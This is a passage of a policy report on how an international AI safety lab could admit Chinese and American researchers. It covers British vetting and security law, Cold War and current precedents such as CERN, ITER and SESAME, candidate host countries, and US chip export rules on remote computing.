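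The study's criticisms of the procedure are stronger. Officials could not interview applicants about their answers, the form had no questions about military ties, political affiliations or promises to share information with their home government, and the FCDO kept no central database of Chinese nationals on the most sensitive courses. The study seems to date from around 2020, before refusals jumped, so some of this may have changed. But the FCDO's current guidance still doesn't mention an interview or list military ties among the information applicants must supply.

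Applicants must list where they studied, so an officer can already see a Beihang degree on the form. A question about military ties would mostly catch people who answered honestly, though a lie would give officials a clear ground for refusal later. An interview would help more, particularly with an AI researcher whose employer has defence customers not listed on the form. Interviews would mean longer waits unless the FCDO hired more people who understand the science.

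The society wants the Home Office to take over ATAS. Chamberlain, who has the opposite complaint about the scheme, also objected that the Home Office issues the visa while the FCDO holds the file. If one department handled both, it would at least know each applicant's status.

Charles Parton, a China specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, found the tighter vetting encouraging "in a sense" but told the Guardian that the government had not said which fields were off limits. He argued that applicants would not waste their time if they knew. Peter Mathieson, the head of Edinburgh University, objected to "blanket" vetting that holds up everybody. For a safety lab, the FCDO could address both complaints by declaring in advance that verification protocols and interpretability on open-weight models raise no weapons concern, and by processing those applications faster.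 It would then have more time for applicants who want to test what information a model can provide about pathogens.

### Rules that apply after she arrives

ATAS checks the scientist once, at the start. Three other sets of rules apply to her employer and her while she works.

The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises academics in its Trusted Research guidance to find out who a foreign partner is, who funds it and what it could do with the results. A university with doubts can also consult the Research Collaboration Advice Team in the science ministry. The advice is not binding, but few universities would want to justify going against it to a minister.

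British export law restricts sharing technology within the country less than American law does. It has no general deemed-export rule, so an engineer in London who shows a Chinese colleague a controlled file has not usually exported it. HM Government's 2025 report explains that the controls do apply to transfers within Britain when the technology is for weapons of mass destruction. They also apply if the engineer emails the file to Hangzhou. Because the law has few ways to stop knowledge from spreading once a foreign researcher has started work, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) partly makes up for this by vetting some researchers beforehand.

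The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in Britain. The offence covers people who didn't know their conduct might help but ought to have known. If a Chinese intelligence officer approached the Hangzhou researcher in London and she described which colleagues could open which files, she could be guilty. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law could require her to help, but that would not excuse her, because the Act's defence for people meeting a legal obligation covers only obligations under British law.

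The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025, has two tiers. Under the first, anyone whom a foreign government directs to influence British politics must register. A Chinese scientist would have to register if she lobbied a British minister on her government's instructions, but not if she published papers and gave talks on her own account. The second tier covers almost any activity in Britain that a listed government directs. It initially listed Russia and Iran but not China. A Russian scientist would probably have to register his research if Moscow sent him to the lab with instructions on what to study, but not if he applied on his own initiative.

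### Jobs inside the UK AI Security Institute

An ATAS certificate would not get the Hangzhou researcher a job at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models before their release. Its staff work in the science ministry, so the rules for government posts apply to them.

Civil service jobs are open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans, so Americans are generally excluded, as Chinese citizens are. The institute has nevertheless encouraged people who do not meet the nationality rules to apply, and it has recruited Americans. In its advertisements, it has asked for a basic check of identity, employment history and criminal record before anyone starts, and has strongly preferred people who could pass the next level, the counter-terrorist check. Some posts require further vetting.

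Each higher level of vetting examines more of a person's past, and officials normally want applicants to have lived in Britain long enough for that past to be checked. The usual minimum is about three years for the counter-terrorist check, five for security check clearance, which allows regular access to secret material, and ten for developed vetting, the highest ordinary level. A scientist who has never lived in Britain meets none of these minimums, whether she comes from China or the United States. But British officials can ask the US government about an American applicant, while they are unlikely to trust what the Chinese government tells them about a Chinese one.

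So a Chinese scientist in Britain could hold a post at a university or an independent lab fairly soon, but could hardly join the institute's tests of unreleased models. If Britain hosted the international lab, the institute could take on the closed-tier work. The Hangzhou researcher could design a test for deception using open-weight models, and the institute's staff could then run it on an unreleased model without showing her the results.

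## How earlier laboratories admitted scientists from rival states

Scientists from rival states have shared laboratories before. Soviet physicists worked at CERN in Geneva during the Cold War, Iranians and Israelis use the SESAME synchrotron in Jordan, and Russian engineers still work with Americans and Chinese on the ITER fusion reactor in France. Each project had to decide who could come, what legal status they would have, what they could see, and what would happen to them if their governments fell out. Most dealt with the last question only when it arose.

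### CERN in the Cold War

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. The founders left the word "Europe" out of the membership rules, which in principle allowed the Soviet Union to join. A Soviet delegation informally proposed joining in 1955, but CERN had stopped admitting members for at least two years, according to *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025).

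Soviet officials were also suspicious of CERN. In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons, told the Communist Party leadership that the United States had orchestrated CERN's creation. He warned that paying for CERN's equipment would not guarantee access to it if there were "possible complications". In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own international laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow.

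The two laboratories then arranged to exchange scientists. CERN's member states agreed in December 1959 on condition that the visits were reciprocal, according to an account in CERN's archives. A bigger agreement followed in 1967, when the Soviet Union was finishing the world's most powerful accelerator at Serpukhov. CERN supplied equipment and expertise in return for the right to do experiments there, according to its magazine, CERN Courier. CERN staff moved to a nearby village with their families. A participant recalls in CERN's *Genuine and equal partners* that they even sent the most powerful computer of the time, though he still does not understand how they managed it.

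Computers caused the most friction. When the British manufacturer ICL wanted to sell large machines to Serpukhov, the United States objected, and the CIA and CoCom, the committee through which Western governments limited exports to the Soviet bloc, became involved. The United States eventually let the sale go ahead with checks on how the Soviet side used the machines. The physics was open, but a computer that analysed particle collisions could also do weapons calculations. A safety lab that gives Chinese staff time on American chips will face the same objection.

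The exchanges continued after the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Some CERN staff did question them when Moscow imprisoned the physicist and human rights activist Yuri Orlov. Governments on both sides wanted the exchanges, partly to show off their science, and some used them for spying, so Hof and colleagues do not treat the exchanges' survival as proof that science rises above politics.

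### Chinese and American scientists at CERN today

Few places have as many Chinese and American scientists working together as CERN. At the end of 2024, it had 2,101 users from American institutes, 472 from Chinese ones and 18 from Iranian ones (CERN, 2025). A user is a scientist who takes part in CERN's experiments but normally remains employed by a university or institute elsewhere. China, Iran and the United States are not member states, so their scientists come under cooperation agreements or through their institutes' membership of a particular experiment.

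China's links with CERN began in the 1970s and became formal with a 1981 agreement, according to the *China* page on CERN's website. Chinese institutes started by contributing parts, such as crystals from Shanghai for a detector, and later joined all four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. Chinese physicists in these experiments work on the same data as their American colleagues and co-author papers with them.

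Shandong University, one of the Chinese participants at CERN, is now on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. The listing does little harm at CERN because the Pentagon funds very little American particle physics. It could do much more harm to a safety lab, since the Pentagon funds a good deal of AI research.

### The end of cooperation with Russia

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council, in which the member states' representatives vote, suspended Russia's observer status. It also halted exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russian and Belarusian institutes. In its resolution (CERN, 2022), the Council declared the aggression contrary to the organisation's values and noted that all 23 member states had voted to condemn it at the United Nations and that Ukraine was an associate member.

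CERN had suspended a country only once before, when it stopped cooperating with Yugoslavia in 1992 after a UN Security Council resolution. Hof and colleagues describe the Russian exclusion as following UN sanctions too, but the UN resolution on Ukraine came from the General Assembly, which cannot impose binding sanctions, so CERN's member states made this decision themselves. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would put a European-led safety lab under similar pressure to exclude Chinese scientists, and China's Security Council veto would not protect them.

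CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let its agreements with Belarus and Russia lapse, on 27 June and 30 November 2024 respectively (CERN 2023). The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relies mostly on anonymous sources, reports that 17 members voted against continuing and six, including Switzerland, abstained. One ambassador said that the real discussions had taken place in governments and ministries.

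It is harder to establish how many people lost their access, because the available counts cover different groups.

| When | Number | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | About 1,000 | Scientists from institutes in Russia, several hundred of them at JINR | Physics Today |
| August 2023 | About 850 | Russian and Belarusian scientists | The Geneva Observer |
| December 2023 | About 500 | Russian and Belarusian scientists | The Geneva Observer |
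| End of 2023 | 779 | Users whose home institute was in Russia | Tsesmelis |
| September 2024 | About 500 | Scientists linked to Russian institutes | The Moscow Times |

The row for the end of 2023 comes from a presentation by Tsesmelis (2024), and the last row from a CERN announcement reported in The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). Five hundred is the best estimate of those affected at the end, but it excludes people who had already left. Far fewer lived near Geneva. The Geneva Observer puts a third of the 500 in the area, while Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, told the Russian state agency TASS that only 25 to 30 Russians had worked at CERN permanently. Kovalchuk has an interest in making the loss look small.

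### Why affiliation decided who stayed

The CERN Council ended cooperation with Russian institutes but did not exclude scientists for being Russian. Its resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024), affirmed that the measures did not affect scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could continue, while a colleague on the same experiment employed in St Petersburg had to leave. In the terms used for visas and vetting, this was institution-based screening, but it considered only a scientist's current employer, not where they had studied.

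The rule gave people a way to stay, and many colleagues helped them use it. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator and experiments, and to those who could not safely return to Russia, some because they had signed statements against the government. In 2023, CERN's managers told its Council that 55 Russian and Belarusian scientists were critical to the Large Hadron Collider, The Geneva Observer reports.

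Scientists who found no new affiliation lost their work at CERN and their right to live in Switzerland or France. CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation*, a guide for its users, explains that their contracts ended automatically on 30 November 2024. They then had to hand in their Swiss or French residence cards, even if the cards had years left. CERN could ask Switzerland for a two-month extension to give them time to settle their affairs. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses.

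Returning to Russia was not safe for everyone. Andrei Seryakov, a physicist who had worked at CERN for ten years, told T-invariant (2024) that St Petersburg State University did not renew his contract because he opposed the war. But the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences told the state agency RIA Novosti (2026) that a programme to find jobs for physicists returning from CERN would start that year. He said many had already come back, but gave no figures. His interview suggests that Russia treats the returners mainly as staff for its own accelerators, but Seryakov's case shows that this depends on their politics.

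The Council did not end CERN's agreement with JINR, an institute in Dubna, Russia, that had its own agreement because it is legally an international organisation with 16 member countries. Contracts for JINR's scientists can run until January 2030, but CERN issues no new ones, which lets existing researchers stay but shuts out their students. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, objects that 93 per cent of JINR's employees and nearly 80 per cent of its budget are Russian. She adds that it works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for seeking military supplies. Her figures make the exception hard to defend on the grounds the Council gave for excluding everyone else. Supporters of the exception answer that it keeps a channel open for later.

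*A Science4Peace initiative* (2024), a position paper by a group of physicists who opposed the whole decision, argues that CERN had until then kept its cooperation independent of national politics. The Geneva Observer quotes the group asking whether countries such as China would still trust CERN. Users from Chinese institutes nevertheless rose from 414 to 472 during 2024, the year in which CERN expelled the Russian institutes. One year is a short test of that trust, though, and China may judge a European lab differently once it has helped to pay for construction, as Russia did with the Large Hadron Collider.

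### ITER

Russia remains a member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. The European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea run the project under a treaty that took effect in 2007. An international organisation with legal immunities employs the staff, who come from all the members, so Chinese, American and Russian engineers work on the same site.

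The ITER treaty lets members leave but not expel one another. When three members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how the EU would end its dependence on Russia at ITER, the energy commissioner replied that the rules allow only voluntary withdrawal. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the resulting exception to Europe's sanctions, and the Romanian version, Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, gives the details. Russia contributes 9.1 per cent of the project. It supplies gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with powerful electromagnetic waves, and one of the large magnets that shape the plasma.

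In June 2026 ITER signed a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on scientific information, research and training. Kovalchuk, of the institute, says it employed 80 per cent of the Russians whom CERN had cut off. The two European projects treated the same employer in opposite ways, mostly because Russia was a founding member of ITER but had a five-year contract with CERN.

Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group argues instead that CERN's example shows ITER's members could legally exclude Russia and lack only the will, according to a summary of her article in European Pravda (2026). She also objects that ITER's immunities weaken sanctions control and that Russia gains access to technology with possible military uses. Those two objections deserve an answer from ITER's members. Her comparison with CERN is weaker, because CERN only had to let an agreement expire, whereas ITER's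 members would have to break a treaty or rewrite it with Russia's consent, and they would still need the Russian parts.

ITER shares information by dividing the work among its members. Each makes its assigned components at home, mostly in its own companies' factories, and ships them to France. Engineers there need to know a magnet's dimensions and how it behaves, but not necessarily how the factory made it. Under the treaty, all members may use the knowledge the project itself produces, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. Companies can protect trade secrets they already had. A member that pays about 9 per cent of the cost can therefore use nearly all the new knowledge, which is a large part of the reason for joining.

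This arrangement has also slowed ITER. Bucknall and colleagues note that the project is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion start-ups may overtake it. Fusion was easy to share while nobody could sell it, but Sehila Gonzalez de Vicente, who directs fusion work at the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, told Euronews that cooperation will probably narrow to allies and trusted partners as companies try to protect valuable technology.

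### SESAME

SESAME, a synchrotron in Allan, Jordan, sends electrons round a ring to produce intense light, mostly X-rays, which scientists use to study proteins, new materials or ancient pottery. Its founders modelled it on CERN, and it opened in 2017 under the auspices of UNESCO. The members include Iran, Israel, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority, Turkey and Cyprus. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus.

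Most of the scientists come for short visits. They propose an experiment to an international committee. If the committee accepts it, they get a few days or weeks at the machine, then take their results home to publish. An Iranian and an Israeli can both be users without ever working together. The statutes exclude secret and military work. Jordan, the host, decides who enters the country. It has diplomatic relations with both Israel and Iran, although it withdrew its ambassador from Tehran in 2016.

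Sanctions affected Iran's payments before they affected its scientists. Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey had each promised $5 million towards the machine, but banks were unwilling to transfer Iranian funds, and Iran also fell behind with its membership fees. A safety lab with Iranian staff or an Iranian contribution would face the same difficulty, even in a country that admits Iranians freely. It would need a licence from the authorities enforcing the sanctions before the first payment is due.

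War can also lead a scientist's own government to discourage travel to a shared laboratory. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and war began in Gaza, the Israeli government advised its citizens to leave Jordan, which hosts the SESAME synchrotron. Israeli scientists with time booked there could then use it only by ignoring that advice.

Two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, were killed in bomb attacks in Tehran in 2010. Iran blamed Israel. Shahriari's work on nuclear engineering is a more likely motive than his work for SESAME, and no public evidence connects the laboratory with either death. Still, scientists from rival states can be in danger from others besides their own governments, so a lab should be careful about publishing staff lists and travel dates.

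### The systems analysis institute in Austria

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is the closest precedent for scientists from two superpowers living and working in one place for years. Scientific academies and similar bodies from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in 1972. Austria gave it a former imperial palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, was its first director, and Jermen Gvishiani, a Soviet official and son-in-law of the Soviet prime minister, chaired its council.

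The institute was formally non-governmental because its members were academies, although governments provided most of the money. Researchers came on contracts or on loan from institutes at home, usually for a year or more. Moscow controlled which Soviet scientists could leave, so the director had to work with people the Soviet academy was willing to send instead of simply choosing the best applicant. A safety lab will depend on a sponsor in Beijing in much the same way.

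The institute studied problems that both blocs shared, such as energy supply, water pollution and food. Researchers built computer models together from data that their governments were willing to release, and published the results. They avoided military questions, which made the institute politically acceptable but also easier to cut, because neither government depended on it.

Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration stopped the American contribution in 1982, partly because of budget cuts and partly out of suspicion. The institute's Soviet secretary, Arkady Belozerov, had left in 1981 after reports from Norway linked him with espionage, and American officials worried that Soviet staff could use the institute to reach Western computers and data. Although Belozerov was an administrator and the institute kept few secrets, the case gave its opponents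 a strong argument.

The National Academy of Sciences withdrew as the American member, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, replaced it using private money. This let American researchers stay, though with less support, and federal funding returned only towards the end of the Cold War. The United States had stopped paying, but nobody had expelled the rival superpower. It also left ITER over cost in the late 1990s, before rejoining in 2003. Losing American funding is probably a greater danger to an AI safety lab than a formal vote to remove Chinese scientists.

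### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet scientists also worked together on nuclear weapons tests, during visits of a few weeks. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither side had ratified it, and they disagreed over how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union preferred to work out an explosion's size from seismic waves measured at a distance. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that requires a cable in the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion is.

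The two governments signed an agreement in May 1988 to try both methods on each other's territory. In August a Soviet team measured an American test in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The visitors were escorted, could bring only permitted equipment, and saw the hole and the cables but not the bomb's design. Each side worried that the other's cable might pick up signals revealing how the weapon worked, and the verification rules that followed allowed devices to block those signals. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

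The experiment involved some of the most secret objects either country owned, so secrecy alone does not rule out joint work. It succeeded because the two sides needed only one number from each explosion and could design the measurement around it.

### How well the comparison fits an AI safety lab

The open tier of a safety lab would closely resemble CERN, since its scientists would also share their data and publish their results. The Hangzhou researcher could work on deception there much as a Chinese physicist works on a detector at CERN.

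CERN publishes its physics results, but an AI company would lose by publishing what it knows about its unreleased models. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes, the accelerator stayed in Geneva, and the physicists who left could not build another from memory. An AI researcher who has learned how a company trains its best model can use that knowledge wherever there are enough chips. CERN could therefore safely admit scientists first and decide later whether to keep working with their governments. If an AI lab showed its staff unreleased models, they would keep what they had learned even after the lab revoked their access.

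ITER's method does not transfer easily either. Engineers in France can test a magnet made in Russia without knowing all of the factory's secrets. Software is harder to share this way, because a partner who receives a model's weights has the model itself. A company could instead keep the model on its own computers and let the lab's scientists send it questions, without sharing the weights. This still carries some risk, because a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate the answers.

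AI researchers' commercial value may matter more than military secrecy. Few private companies compete for particle physicists, so Moscow could let them go to Geneva without weakening an industry. If DeepSeek sent a researcher to the lab, it would lose someone valuable, and an American company would pay a lot to hire her when her two years ended. This gives DeepSeek a reason to refuse even if no government objects. The lab could promise not to place its staff with companies during their stay, but it could not stop them from accepting jobs afterwards.

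Supporters of a joint lab can fairly reply that the Cold War cases involved dangerous knowledge too. Many Soviet physicists who came to CERN were capable of weapons work, and Western governments admitted them anyway. This was tolerable because the experiments themselves had no military use. The line is less clear in safety research, because evaluation methods also help developers improve their models. The Joint Verification Experiment suggests a solution for verification tools, which can be designed to report one agreed quantity, such as the computing power used in a training run. It offers little help with testing for dangerous abilities, because nobody yet has a measure for them comparable to kilotons for nuclear tests.

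An AI safety lab would also have less time. Four years passed between the first contacts in Geneva and an agreement on exchanges, and another eight before CERN's staff moved to Serpukhov. AI companies release new models every few months. A lab that took twelve years to settle its rules would be studying systems that no longer mattered, so it would do better to start with short visits on one verification project and add long-term posts later.

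The lessons about staff apply best to an AI lab because they do not depend on the research subject. CERN's users lost their contracts and residence cards because their employers were in Russia. If the Hangzhou researcher comes on leave from her company and the lab copies CERN's rule, she could lose her post over a decision that neither she nor the lab made. If the lab employs her directly, a break with Chinese institutes need not end her contract, although her company may be less willing to release her permanently. Her contract should also guarantee that, in a crisis, she gets at least a year's pay, continued access to her published data and help finding another post, since two months is very little time to move a family.

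Beijing would want the lab to guarantee, as ITER does, that no member can be expelled. After 2022, European governments would hesitate to give any rival state that guarantee. Both might accept a fixed-term agreement that governments could end with two years' notice, which would give scientists time to finish their work.

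## Which other countries could host both Americans and Chinese

The lab has so far been in Geneva, with California and Britain as alternatives, but other countries could host it. The Hangzhou researcher needs approval to leave China wherever the lab is. Americans can travel to any of the places below without their government's permission, although those with security clearances must report the trip. The sites therefore differ mainly in whom they let in, what work they allow, and how Beijing and Washington treat people who come back. The lab also needs computers, and American export law covers most of the best chips.

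### Singapore

Singapore has already brought both groups together on a small scale. On 26 April 2025 its government hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the participants. It also lists 11 contributors from Chinese universities and state-backed institutes, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but nobody from a Chinese AI developer. Euronews (2025) reported that people from the United States and China attended.

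Chinese companies joined the following year. A second meeting, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. At least 14 of them work for organisations in mainland China, including five at Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. This suggests that the five companies did not object to their researchers working on safety with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It does not prove that the five researchers were allowed to travel, because contributors could comment in writing and ByteDance has a large office in Singapore.

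Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the 2026 meeting that hosting such dialogue was an honour (Teo 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The host of a joint lab will have to spend money and put up with complaints from two larger powers, so it helps if its government wants the role.

A Chinese scientist can visit Singapore for 30 days without a visa under a 2024 agreement between the two governments, and an American can stay for up to 90. Both need an Employment Pass to take a job. Singapore awards points for salary and qualifications, with extra points for occupations in short supply, which have included AI scientists. It also awards points for diversity, but not to applicants whose nationality already makes up a quarter of the employer's professional staff. Chinese and American applicants to a lab that was 30 per cent Chinese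 and 30 per cent American would get no diversity points, though a well-paid AI researcher would probably pass without them.

Singapore has no published clearance scheme for foreign researchers like Britain's ATAS. Its government research campus, CREATE, has hosted centres run by MIT, Berkeley, ETH Zurich and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so Americans have worked close to staff of a Chinese university that the Pentagon now lists. Each centre worked mainly with Singaporean partners, so the campus is a weaker precedent than a joint team would be. Singapore has also acted against alleged spying. In 2017 it cancelled the permanent residence of Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor, whom it accused of working with intelligence agents of a foreign country it did not name.

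Chinese scientists may find it harder to leave for Singapore than for Geneva. After Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, Chinese founders kept relocating there but became more discreet about it, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. Several recent arrivals said they would not go back because of reports that the travel curbs now cover relatives. Such cases give Chinese officials reason to wonder whether a scientist who takes a two-year post in Singapore will return when it ends.

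However, Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing had opposed Manus's American buyer and not the company's own business. By October 2026 the authorities had lifted the exit restrictions on its founder, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, according to the newspaper's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that month were in Beijing. A lab that borrows scientists for a fixed term and belongs to no American company should be easier for Beijing to accept.

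A lab in Singapore could also hire Chinese scientists who already live there. A Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that Singapore was the fifth most common place for leading Chinese AI researchers to do postgraduate study, after China, the United States, South Korea and Britain. Many stay on to work, and they would not have to negotiate leaving China unless they went home for a visit.

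### The American chip rule of November 2026

Singapore's main weakness as a site is its supply of computers. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule on advanced AI chips abroad. American law already stopped Chinese companies from buying these chips, but they could legally rent them in other countries. Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to a White House account that Ryan Fedasiuk cites in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from getting round its limits through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

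Exporters now need an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Officials will judge each application by its effect on American security and how well the destination country polices exports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

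A lab run by Singapore's government would need a licence for its own cluster even if it employed no Chinese scientists. Instead, it could rent chips from an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore, or an American university's centre there could own the machines. Either way, an American organisation would control the lab's computers, and Beijing could reasonably worry that Chinese staff would lose their accounts in the next dispute.

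Another part of the rule applies in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also covers Russian and Iranian companies, and a company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The limit applies to companies rather than individual citizens, so the Hangzhou researcher's work for a lab that employs her should not count towards it. If she is on leave from a Chinese company and runs experiments for it, however, the lab is providing that company with computing power.

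A lab with 500 H100s would stay under the limit no matter who used them, as long as it kept its machines separate from other centres. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A small lab that shared work with a national supercomputer might therefore have to count both. Training a model for a Chinese partner could also require a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It is less clear whether a lab would need a licence if it published a model's weights for everyone.

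Garekar wrote that the rule would take effect 90 days after publication, but Morrison Foerster's alert, written on the day of publication, gives the effective date as 19 November 2026. The 90-day period, which ends in mid-February 2027, applies to data centres that already serve large Chinese customers and want a licence to continue.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because officials consider them less dangerous. It does not exempt safety research. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so Singapore or a group of universities could ask for an exemption now, perhaps for non-commercial labs that publish their results. The rule does remove an earlier control on exporting the weights of certain AI models. An American developer deciding whether to give the lab an unreleased model would have one fewer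 licence to consider, but the same commercial reasons to refuse.

The list of five countries may not last. Fedasiuk, who helped write CSET's study of Proclamation 10043, expects Washington to look at other markets. He also recalls that Commerce Department lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over computing power abroad, so somebody may challenge the rule in court. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported Beijing's opposition to the rule on the day Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. A lab that limits Chinese staff's computer use on American instructions should expect Chinese officials to treat it as part of the same dispute.

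### Switzerland

Switzerland lets Americans and Chinese work there on almost the same terms. Neither group has the free movement rights of European Union citizens, so an ordinary employer must usually show that it found no suitable Swiss or European candidate. The government also caps the permits, recently at 8,500 a year. Americans can visit for 90 days without a visa, while Chinese citizens need one. International organisations avoid the caps because their staff receive residence cards from the foreign ministry. A lab created by treaty could therefore admit both nationalities in the same way, as CERN does.

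A lab inside a Swiss university would come under that university's security checks. In 2024 ETH Zurich, the country's leading technical university, published criteria for screening applicants, based on its duties under export-control and sanctions law. Staff consider where an applicant comes from, where they studied, who funds them and what they want to work on. Chinese students complained that this amounted to a ban, and the university replied that it does not reject anyone for nationality alone.

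ETH thus screens by both nationality and institution. A Beihang graduate with a Chinese government scholarship who wants to work on AI for drones would do badly on every criterion. The Hangzhou researcher would do better because she has a European salary and her project is on open-weight models. If ETH turned her down, she could apply to another Swiss university, whereas in Britain the same government office would check her at every university.

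Switzerland depends on foreign chips for its largest computers. Alps, its national supercomputer in Lugano, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Swiss purchases of advanced chips while leaving closer allies such as Germany and Britain uncapped. Trump's officials never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. A lab does not need a licence to buy chips just because it is in Switzerland, but the worldwide limit on Chinese companies' access still applies. That limit, roughly 750 chips, would allow them about 7 per cent of Alps.

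Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, which should help a Chinese scientist when she returns home from Geneva. Chinese officials may still hold it against Switzerland that it adopted most of the European Union's sanctions against Russia. For an American, two years in Geneva is unremarkable, but the grant rules on Chinese co-authors would apply there as they do in California.

### Germany

Among European Union countries, Germany has the research institutes and the computers to host a lab. The supercomputer at Jülich has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the American chip rule does not require a licence for shipments just because they are going to Germany. Americans and Chinese can apply for the same residence permit for researchers, which requires an agreement with a recognised research organisation. Americans may apply after they arrive, but Chinese citizens need a visa before they enter,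 which gives German officials time for security checks.

Under European Union law, the holder of a researcher's permit can spend up to 180 days in any 360 at an institute in most other member states, an advantage that neither Britain nor Switzerland can offer. A Chinese scientist based in Munich could work with a partner in Paris for four months without applying for a new work visa.

German universities largely make their own decisions about risky applicants. In 2023 the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, worried about espionage, stopped accepting researchers whose only income was a scholarship from the China Scholarship Council. The council requires its scholars to return to China and work there after their studies. The university's rule is based on a researcher's funding, so a scientist paid by the lab would satisfy it.

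Public criticism may deter German scientists more than the law does. *Newsline Research Security* (2026), a weekly newsletter from the University of Regina in Canada, reports that German researchers had faced criticism for attending conferences with Chinese and Russian institutions on subjects that included drones, hypersonic technology and AI. Safety research is very different from work on hypersonic weapons, but a news article linking a professor to a Chinese university may not explain the difference. A lab in Germany would need to publish its project list early so that its staff could show it to journalists.

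### Canada

Americans can enter Canada without a visa and apply for a work permit at the border, but Chinese scientists must apply from abroad and may face a long security review. In December 2023 the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to Yuekang Li, a Beihang graduate who wanted to do a doctorate in engineering at the University of Waterloo. Nobody accused him of spying, but the visa officer thought China might pressure him to pass on what he learned, and the court found this a reasonable ground for refusal.

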